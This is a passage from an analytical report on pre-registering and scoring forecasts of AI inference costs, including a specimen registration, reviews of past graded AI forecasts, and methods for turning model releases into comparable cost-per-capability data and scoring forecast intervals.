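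Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, still recommend registering this kind of analysis. A hindcast is better evidence if its author fixed the rules before opening the data than if they adjusted them along the way. But only a forecast of the future can rule out knowledge of the outcome. It also has to look far enough ahead to be a useful test, because the lowest price for a capability often stays the same until someone releases a cheaper model, which makes next week's price easy to predict.

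Hindcasts have a big advantage in quantity. Farmer and Lafond could score thousands of them, while a dated forecast yields one result after a long wait. It therefore makes sense to use hindcasts to set the width of an interval and dated forecasts to check it.

### What to register

A registered cost forecast should specify:

- The quantity, including the test, the score and the unit.
- The data source and the date on which the forecaster saved a copy, because providers change their price pages and testers revise scores.
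- Which models count. This is the frontier rule, and it decides whether a preview or a model open only to invited customers can set the lowest price.
- How to treat discounts and reasoning tokens, which are the tokens a model produces while working out its answer.
- The horizon, as a calendar date.
- The interval and its probability.
- The scoring rule.
- A rival forecast to beat, because a curve can be accurate and still be no better than a simpler guess.
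- The result that would make the author abandon the model.

The example below uses the invented series from the previous section, in which the price of a capability has fallen by a factor of five each year and is now one dollar.

| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 1 December 2026, in a public registry that time-stamps documents |
| Quantity | Lowest cost per question, in US dollars without inflation adjustment, at which an eligible model scores at least 75% on version 1 of Test A, averaged over four runs |
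| Data source | Test A's results page and the providers' price pages. The author archived both on 1 December 2026, along with the seven half-yearly prices behind the forecast, and will archive them again on each outcome date |
| Eligible models | Models that anyone has been able to buy access to for at least 30 days, excluding previews. Openly published models count at the lowest price that any public host charges |
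| Reasoning tokens | Included. The cost is the whole bill for the test divided by the number of questions |
| Discounts | Excluded, whether for delayed processing, repeated text, large volumes or promotions |
| Model | Random walk with drift in the log price, fitted to all six half-yearly changes, without a correction for persistent shocks |
| Outcome dates | 1 December 2027 and 1 December 2028 |
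| Central forecasts | $0.20 in 2027 and $0.04 in 2028 |
| 90% intervals | $0.039 to $1.04 in 2027 and $0.003 to $0.54 in 2028, from the Student distribution |
| Scoring rule | Whether the price is inside the interval, and the absolute difference between the logarithms of the central forecast and the actual price |
| Rival forecast | The price falls 1.49-fold a year, in line with AI chips, to $0.67 in 2027 and $0.45 in 2028 |
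| Abandonment | The author will abandon the model if the 2028 price is outside its interval, or if the rival has the smaller error on both dates |
| Fallback | If the testers change the questions, the author will use the archived version. If nobody can run that version, the author will report the forecast as void |
| Amendments | The author will date and explain each one, and will score both the original and the amended forecast |

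The specimen forecast has two outcome dates because the first is a weak test. Old models usually stay on sale for a while, so the lowest price rarely rises, and the 2027 price is unlikely to exceed $1.04. The forecast would therefore count as a hit even after a year without progress.

The rival forecast is needed for a similar reason. If the price only kept pace with chips, it would be 45 cents in 2028, which is still inside the interval but closer to the rival forecast. The rival is closer for any price above about 37 cents in 2027 or 13 cents in 2028.

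An abandonment rule can also reject a good model. The author would abandon the specimen's model about one time in five even if it is right, and a little over three times in four if the price instead tracks chips with the same volatility as before. Registering forecasts for several capabilities would improve these odds, but their prices are likely to move together, which limits the improvement.

The forecaster also has to publish every registration. Nosek and colleagues point out that one popular service, AsPredicted, lets users keep their forms private forever. Someone could register twenty curves there and publish only the one that fitted.

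### GPT-4's loss and coding score

One of the best-known advance predictions in AI concerned performance, not price. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts based on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. One was for the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, on a collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI fitted this curve to the smaller models:

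loss = a · C^b + c

Here C is the training compute and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a test of writing short programs in Python. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

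These results show that a fitted curve can hold a thousandfold beyond its data when one company controls the training method and the test. Price forecasters don't have that control. OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute it used or give error bounds, so outsiders can't refit the curve or judge how large a miss would have been surprising.

### What happens when forecasters are graded

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The authors grade their own predictions but publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can check the verdicts.

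Some of the verdicts look generous. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that smaller models would match the best accuracy on the image test ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters. This was close to a forecast of algorithmic progress, since it fixed the score and predicted a fall in the resources needed. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as a hit because a model with 475 million parameters scored 89.53%. The record was 90.88%, held by a model with 2.44 billion parameters, so the smaller model fell short of the score and had about a fifth of the parameters, not a tenth. By the report's own rules, this should have been at most a partial hit.

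The authors say they never edit their predictions, but a note on the scorecard shows that they loosened another one after publication. The 2023 prediction was that a large AI company would buy a chip company, and the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". They graded the prediction as a hit.

The report's clearest cost forecast was wrong. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody had done so by the deadline, though the authors say later events have made that verdict out of date.

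The 2025 AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
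| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion if it had tripled, which was at the high end of what many forecasters expected.

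The benchmark results had problems too. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the test's seven tasks, and some of the strongest models had no score. None of the questions were about prices or training costs.

The way graders combine results can change a forecast's score. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop over the following years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each measure's actual pace with the scenario's and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace.

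The AI Futures Project preferred to give compute less weight because it considered compute less informative about AI progress than direct measures of capability. This made the scenario look worse, so the choice doesn't seem self-serving, but a registered rule would have settled the weighting beforehand. A more basic question is which forecast to score. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had published, because the published chart contained an error. The score should use the published path, since that is the forecast others could see.

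Some people who grade forecasts now register their own standards. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), for example, grades a 2024 essay on the path to advanced AI and registers the evidence that would change each verdict.

### Forecasts of compute costs

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 participants were asked to predict the lowest retail price of computation, spending on compute for the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training a model for ImageNet. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", who had performed unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Epoch AI's estimates with the answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who took each question.

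By 2023, a dollar already bought more computation than the median superforecaster had expected for 2024, so the price forecast failed a year before its deadline. Epoch AI's estimate also fell outside the forecasters' 90% range, although that range describes uncertainty in the median forecast rather than in the outcome. Some forecasters had started from old data and unknowingly predicted that future computation would cost more than it already did.

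The spending forecast was also too low. The median estimate for the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4, using Epoch AI's database. The error is partly excusable because the forecasters finished in October 2022, when, as *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out, it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4.

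Their longer forecasts also look too slow so far. The medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest experiment will double every 8.4 years. Epoch AI reports that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which means it doubles in less than seven months. Growth will have to slow before 2050, so this part of the forecast could still prove accurate.

The efficiency forecast implied that the compute needed for a given ImageNet result would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. Epoch AI estimated from past data that it halved about every nine months. Hadshar considered it too early to say which was closer.

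The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises 38 questions from the tournament that have since been settled, but does not give final scores for the three on compute. Across the 38, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better, but still did not beat extending the trend. This is good evidence for including a rival forecast in every registration.

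### When the measure becomes obsolete

The main objection to pre-registration in AI is that the field moves too quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. A forecaster may then have to score a prediction about a test that nobody cares about. Some measures disappear. The AI Digest survey had asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. Forecasts also miss new measures. *AI 2027* contains no predictions for several recent benchmarks that the AI Futures Project regards as among the most important, because they did not exist when it was written.

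Saturation is less of a problem for cost forecasts than for capability forecasts. If the best models score 100%, an analyst can still ask how cheaply a model can reach 75%. But testers may stop running the old test on new, cheap models, or its questions may leak into training data, letting models reach the score by memorising answers.

Fallback rules cover the problems a forecaster can foresee. Nosek and colleagues recommend registering a decision tree, which sets out what the researcher will do in each case. The specimen's tree is short, with an archived test and then a void result, but a forecaster could add a second test and specify exactly when to use it. Groups that make many forecasts could share one set of standard rules.

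The forecaster can amend the registration to deal with unforeseen problems. *Striving for transparent and credible research* describes a system in which researchers can update a time-stamped plan and label the update "transparent changes". Readers can then see both versions. Amending the plan does little harm before any relevant data arrive and is riskier afterward, but Nosek and colleagues consider a registration with openly reported changes much better than none.

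Scoring both the original and the amended forecast shows whether the change mattered. Suppose Test A's questions leak in mid-2027 and the specimen's author switches to Test B. If both forecasts are right or both are wrong, the switch made little difference. If only the amended forecast is right, readers should give it less weight, because the author chose Test B after seeing six months of new prices. The amended forecast should also start from the price on the day of the change, so that its score does not count a fall that had already happened.

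A forecaster could still avoid failure by amending forecasts often or by declaring them void when they look likely to miss. The published record should therefore include the number of amended and void forecasts alongside the hits and misses.

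## Turning new AI systems into comparable cost data

Testing a registered forecast requires an outcome to compare it with, but developers usually publish only token prices and some test scores for a new model. An analyst has to convert these into the price of a fixed capability, using the same method for every model, because a change of method partway through a series can look like a change in price.

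### From a release to a data point

For fixed-capability cost, the analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose a test and a threshold score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond.
2. Run the new model on the test, or find a published score, and check that it reaches the threshold.
3. Count the tokens the model used, including reasoning tokens.
4. Multiply each kind of token by its price on the relevant date, and divide the total by the number of questions.
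5. Compare the result with the cheapest model that had already passed. If the new model is cheaper, it becomes the next data point. Otherwise the lowest price stays where it was.

Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens and bill reasoning as output, so the fourth step is:

cost per question = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / number of questions

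The price on the right date can be hard to find because providers overwrite old price pages. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues recovered past prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that tracks the prices and performance of AI models. They multiplied these by token counts that Epoch AI had published with its test results. Many archived pages failed to load, so the data may show some price changes months late.

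Epoch AI's study of March 2025 used a simpler version, with the price per million tokens in place of the cost per question. One of its thresholds was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, which produced this series:

| Date | New cheapest model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
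| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

A regression on the logarithms of these six prices gives a fall of about 40-fold a year. The random-walk method uses only the first and last prices and gives about 27-fold. That rate drops to about 21-fold if the period is extended to February 2025, when the newest model in the data came out and was no cheaper. The regression leaves out the months after the last record low, although a long wait for the next one is evidence that the fall has slowed.

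Test scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond scores with Artificial Analysis's scores for the same models and found an average difference of 2.9 percentage points. The threshold here was also an assumption, because Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4 and used that of a version released three months later. Claude 3 Haiku only just reached this threshold, but leaving it out changes the fitted rate very little, so the uncertainty hardly matters in this case. However, keeping the cheapest model that passes tends to favor lucky scores. If several cheap models are slightly below the threshold, one of them may pass by chance and make the capability look cheaper than it is.

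### When cheaper tokens cost more

In a hypothetical example, model A is the cheapest model to reach 75% on a test. Model B is then released, with a much lower price per token, but it uses more tokens to reason. For simplicity, the example ignores input tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Output tokens per question | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per question | 2.0 cents | 3.2 cents |
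| Score | 76% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer | 2.6 cents | 4.0 cents |

Tracking token prices would show a 60% fall from model A to model B, but model B costs 60% more per question, so an analyst who tracks cost per question would keep model A as the cheapest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and compared them in pairs. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more across all the tasks. If each listed price were a single rate per token, Gemini 3 Flash would have used about five and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

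A series of token prices can also rise while the cost of reaching a given score falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token had almost tripled.

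Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the last row of the example as their measure:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt is correct

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is twice the cost of an attempt. To estimate it, the analyst runs the model several times on each problem and divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer, which is negligible on a test with an answer key but can be large in real work.

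For each problem, Erol and colleagues then take the cheapest option, which can be a human expert. This keeps the cost finite when no model can find the answer. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. Much of that difference probably comes from problems that GPT-4o could rarely solve, where the cost is the expert's fee. A fall in the average cost therefore combines cheaper answers with a growing share of problems that AI can solve.

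### The main estimates

Epoch AI applied its cheapest-model rule to six benchmarks and several thresholds on each. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. That estimate is based on four models released over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, or about 63-fold. The 900-fold figure is that pace extended to a whole year.

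Gundlach and colleagues instead fitted one equation to all the models on a test:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%. This stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The equation estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

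| Test | Yearly fall, best models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so the data are consistent with no fall. All three intervals describe the average trend, not the next year's price. They may also be too narrow, because a model whose price changes counts as separate observations. For example, the full GPQA Diamond dataset has 138 prices for 93 models.

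A single rate also leaves out large differences between thresholds. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a new record takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much. The rise is uncertain because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

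For coding tasks, the estimated rate at which costs fall depends heavily on the choice of regression. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and revise it. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for about $0.0014. Across eleven score levels, an ordinary regression, which assumes that the dates are exact and all the scatter is in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.37 months. Assuming that all the scatter is in the dates gives 1.67 months, and Deming regression, which allows for scatter in both, gives 1.99 months. Although these estimates differ by less than a month, they correspond to yearly falls of 33-fold, 146-fold and 65-fold, respectively.

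The first two methods differ more when the line fits badly. The shorter halving time divided by the longer one equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains, which is 0.70 for WeirdML. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with about a year of cost data, the halving times are 2.43 and 1.03 months, so R² is only 0.42. At those rates, costs fall 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold a year, respectively. Ordinary regression is the better choice for forecasting costs because the forecaster knows the date and wants to predict the cost. It also gives nearly the same rate for both benchmarks.

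The estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. In February, Epoch AI put the yearly fall very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold. The 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye describe comes from Epoch AI's September report *The plunging price of thought*, which covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Zhu estimates a much slower capability-adjusted fall of 40% a year, with alternative methods giving between 29% and 59%.

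| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that passes, excluding reasoning models | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | A correct answer, from a model or an expert | 24.5-fold (MATH-500), 3.2-fold (AIME 2024) |
| WeirdML coding tasks | June 2023 to mid-2025 | A task at a fixed score | 33-fold to 146-fold |
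| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test at a fixed score | 5-fold to 12-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2023 to 2026 | A given level of performance by the cheapest route | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Listed token prices across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold |

### Do the lower figures refute the higher ones?

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 figures. They price whole tests instead of tokens, they study a later period, and they include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Because the studies differ in all three ways, comparing their rates doesn't reliably test either one.

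The difference between cost per token and cost per test probably explains part of the gap. Epoch AI recalculated six of its trends using the cost of running the test, and the largest change was from 400-fold to 200-fold a year. That change is too small to account for the gap, but Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models, whose token use varies most.

Timing is a weaker explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was new. But Epoch AI's fastest trends began after January 2024, and when it excluded earlier data, its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Both studies cover April 2024 to early 2025, so any slowdown would have had to come mostly after early 2025.

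The number of models matters because the studies use them differently. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each threshold, often with only a few record-setting models, and so few models can produce extreme rates. Gundlach and colleagues averaged over many thresholds. Their 31-fold rate for the highest-scoring group is well within Epoch AI's range, so the results conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

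Zhu's much lower rate is a different measure because it covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each level. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 1.6-fold a year, and the lowest among models above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold. These rates are closer to what the threshold studies measure, but they leave out changes in token use. Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

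The timing of a measurement can also change the result. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models appeared, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A test of a forecast for August 2025 would have missed a drop of about 20% the following month.

Slower price declines in a later period can count against a forecast that extended an earlier trend, but they cannot show that prices fell more slowly in the earlier period. Epoch AI warned that its fastest trends might not last. Extending its 40-fold yearly decline from Phi 4's price of $0.12 per million tokens would have given a forecast of about $0.001 for matching GPT-4's score by the end of March 2026. The lowest input price in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, whose data reach early 2026, is $0.01. Even if that model could match GPT-4's score, the forecast would have been too low by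 a factor of about ten.

A clean test of the 2025 estimate would apply its thresholds, token prices and exclusion of reasoning models to models released since. The result might be of little practical interest now that reasoning models are so common, but it would show whether the measured trend continued.

### Saturated and leaked tests

Benchmark saturation usually matters little for a fixed threshold, but it is a bigger problem for a regression that adjusts for the score. If two models cost the same and both score 98%, they count as equally capable in the regression even if the newer one is much better, so the regression understates the fall in price. Zhu counts one saturated benchmark if the best models must score within 2 percentage points of the maximum, three if the cutoff is 5 points, and six if it is 10.

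Contamination usually has the opposite effect, because a cheap model that has memorised leaked questions makes the price appear to fall faster than it really did. Epoch AI noted that developers seemed to have used knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024, which is also when its fastest trends began. In 2026 it described its earlier estimate as probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

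Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them for unexpected differences between models released in different years, and six showed them. Leaked questions could explain these differences, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. It changed the price trend much more. Zhu's index works roughly like this:

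change in adjusted log price = change in average log price − (price gradient × gain in capability)

The price gradient is the increase in log price that goes with a given increase in capability. Removing the suspect benchmarks roughly halved it. The yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32% under the method that takes each capability estimate at face value, and from 40% to 29% under Zhu's pre-specified method. The second change is small enough to be due to chance. Two capability scales can rank models in the same order but place them at different distances from each other, and the index depends on those distances.

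### Price changes on old models

The price of a capability can fall without a new model release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. If Luna was already the cheapest model to reach some threshold, the price of reaching that threshold also fell by 80%. Epoch AI treats such a cut as a new data point with its own date. GPT-3, for example, appears in its data at $60 per million tokens in 2021 and at $20 in September 2022.

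Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models became more expensive when cheap providers stopped offering them. They excluded these price rises because the rises do not reflect technical progress. That makes sense for measuring progress, but a forecast of what customers will pay should include them, because customers can't buy from a provider that no longer offers the model. The analyst should decide in advance whether to track the lowest price so far or the lowest price currently available.

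Some studies use current prices for old models because better data isn't available. The WeirdML figures, for example, are based on summer 2025 prices even for earlier dates. This matters little for models sold only by their developer, since developers rarely change a model's price after release. It is a bigger problem for openly published models, because competing providers may have lowered their prices since release, in which case the data would show low prices before they were available.

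A change in the source of the prices can create a false trend. Zhu took prices up to July 2026 from archived pages and August prices from live ones. The first version of the study included August and found an adjusted price fall of 52% a year. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source. Ending the series in July reduced the estimate to 40% a year. A rule Zhu had set before looking at the August result would have kept August, and Zhu reports both versions.

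### Revised tests and units

Sometimes the test itself changes. A new version may correct bad questions or add harder ones, so a score of 75% on it isn't equivalent to 75% on the old version. The best remedy is to run both versions on the same models and estimate how the scores correspond. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to improve its uncertainty estimates. A forecast of the price of reaching a given ECI score therefore needs to state which version of the index it uses.

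The amount of text in a token can also change. *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing* reports that a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, raised bills for Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 35% while its listed price stayed the same. A series of token prices would not have shown this increase.

### An audit of the evidence

Many forecasts of AI progress combine records that different groups collected for different purposes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) tested whether those records fit together. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the planned analysis without strong assumptions, so Costa audited the data instead.

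The audit covers public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose 62 AI systems and recorded 144 dated events with their sources, including releases, test results and corrections to tests. Costa then counted how many systems had the measurements needed for a forecast, and checked whether successive versions of a benchmark used comparable scales.

Only seven of the systems have both a training compute estimate and a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. Compute estimates exist for 43 systems, and the research organisation METR has measured time horizons for 26. The gaps differ between open and closed models. All 35 openly published models have compute estimates but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate. An estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given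 time horizon is falling would therefore rest on seven closed models, which may not be typical.

Costa also compared METR's original time horizons with those from its revised test suite, using seven systems that had both. The analysis fitted this line to the logarithms of the time horizons:

new score = α + β · old score

If β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new suite. Switching suites partway through a series would make progress appear to speed up even if nothing about the models had changed.

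The choice of scale can also affect the comparison. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, β was 0.98 using logits of the scores but 1.98 using their logarithms. With so few systems, these comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a β of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), so any flaw in its methods would affect most of the evidence. But Costa selected the systems by hand, and a different selection could give different percentages. The line fits also do not account for error in the old scores.

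Costa's audit mainly covers capability and compute, and only one of its quantitative results concerns efficiency. But the price studies have a similar weakness. *The Price of Progress*, Zhu's index and Epoch AI's 2025 study all take most or all of their prices from Artificial Analysis, and all use test scores from Epoch AI. A systematic error in either source could affect all three. Erol and colleagues ran the models themselves, as did WeirdML's testers, so their results are a more independent check.

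## Judging new observations against the stated bounds

Once an analyst has a price that meets the registered rules, the test takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In the invented forecast from the earlier sections, a capability costs $1 today and the central forecast for next year is 20 cents. The 90% interval runs from $1.04, essentially no fall, to just under 4 cents, a 26-fold fall. Suppose the price turns out to be 50 cents.

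### One observation, step by step

1. Subtract the logarithm of the forecast from the logarithm of the actual price. The log error is ln 0.50 − ln 0.20 = 0.92. It is positive because the price fell less than the central forecast.
2. Divide by the forecast's standard deviation, which the random-walk formula put at 0.816. The result is 1.12.
3. Find that value in the predicted distribution, here the Student distribution with five degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of past changes). About 84% of the distribution lies below it.

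Statisticians call the result of step 3 the probability integral transform, or PIT. It is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. A 90% interval covers PITs from 0.05 to 0.95, so a price of 50 cents is inside. A 30-fold fall, to 3.3 cents, has a PIT of 0.04 and is just outside.

The PIT records where in the forecast distribution an observation falls, not just whether it falls inside the interval. If the forecasts are right, PITs from many of them should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clustering near 0 and 1 means the intervals are too narrow, and clustering near 0.5 means they are too wide. If most PITs are above 0.5, prices are falling more slowly than forecast.

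Small departures from an even spread are not alarming. Lafond and colleagues simulated 200 technologies that followed their cost model exactly, and the PITs were still slightly uneven when each forecast used only five past changes.

The lowest price for a capability rarely rises, so nearly all the misses in this example will come from unusually fast falls. The 90% interval should therefore contain about 95% of outcomes.

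### Why coverage is not enough

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and a forecaster can easily game it without providing any useful information about prices. A forecaster who always predicts something between a thousandfold rise and a thousandfold fall will almost never miss. Someone who wants exactly 90% coverage can give nine intervals that wide and one so narrow that the outcome will almost certainly fall outside it.

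A good score therefore has to reward precision as well as hits. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In their 2007 journal version, higher scores are better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better. The two scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

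Their interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing it:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the probability left outside, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The distance is zero if the outcome is inside. (An earlier version in slides by Gneiting multiplies everything by 2α, which doesn't affect comparisons between 90% intervals.)

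The factor 2/α rewards forecasters for reporting the bounds they believe. Raising the upper bound by a small amount always increases the penalty for width by that amount, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by 2/α times as much whenever the outcome is above the bound. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so raising the bound lowers the expected total penalty until the chance of an outcome above it falls to one in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side.

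The table scores three 90% intervals, with widths and distances measured in natural logarithms of the price.

| 90% interval | 2-fold fall | 5-fold fall | 30-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% rise to 26-fold fall | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold to 8-fold fall | 9.1 | 1.0 | 27.4 |
| 1,000-fold rise to 1,000-fold fall | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

The very wide interval contains the price in every column, but it always scores far worse than the random-walk interval. The narrow interval easily gets the best score if the price falls fivefold, but scores very badly if it doesn't. Under the random-walk model, the narrow interval has only about a 43% chance of containing the price.

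The interval score uses only the two bounds. The log score uses the whole distribution:

log score = −ln(predicted density at the outcome)

The density is high for outcomes the forecaster considered likely. For the random-walk forecast, a fivefold fall scores 0.8, a twofold fall 1.4 and a 30-fold fall 2.8. Unlike the interval score, this score distinguishes between the first two outcomes, which are both inside the interval.

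The log score also heavily penalizes forecasts that assign almost no probability to extreme outcomes. If the price fell 200-fold, the Student distribution would score 5.6, while a normal distribution with the same center and standard deviation would score 10.9 because its tails are much thinner. With few past data, the choice of distribution can therefore affect the log score more than the choice of trend.

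### Counting misses

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecast. With five independent 90% intervals, the chance of two or more misses is about 8%, and of three or more about 0.9%. Two misses should therefore make a forecaster suspicious, and three are hard to explain by chance.

A test of five intervals can still miss a poor method. If stated 90% intervals contain the price only half the time, three or more of the five will miss in only half of such tests. With 20 intervals, an analyst who rejects any method with five or more misses would reject this one more than 99% of the time, and would reject one with true 90% coverage about 4% of the time. Smaller faults take more outcomes to detect. An analyst needs about 70 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting that coverage is 80% instead of 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

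### Why five models are not five tests

The calculations that call for 70 outcomes require independent errors, but errors in forecasts of AI costs have several causes in common. AI companies release models quickly, so 70 outcomes might not take long to collect, but their errors would not be independent.

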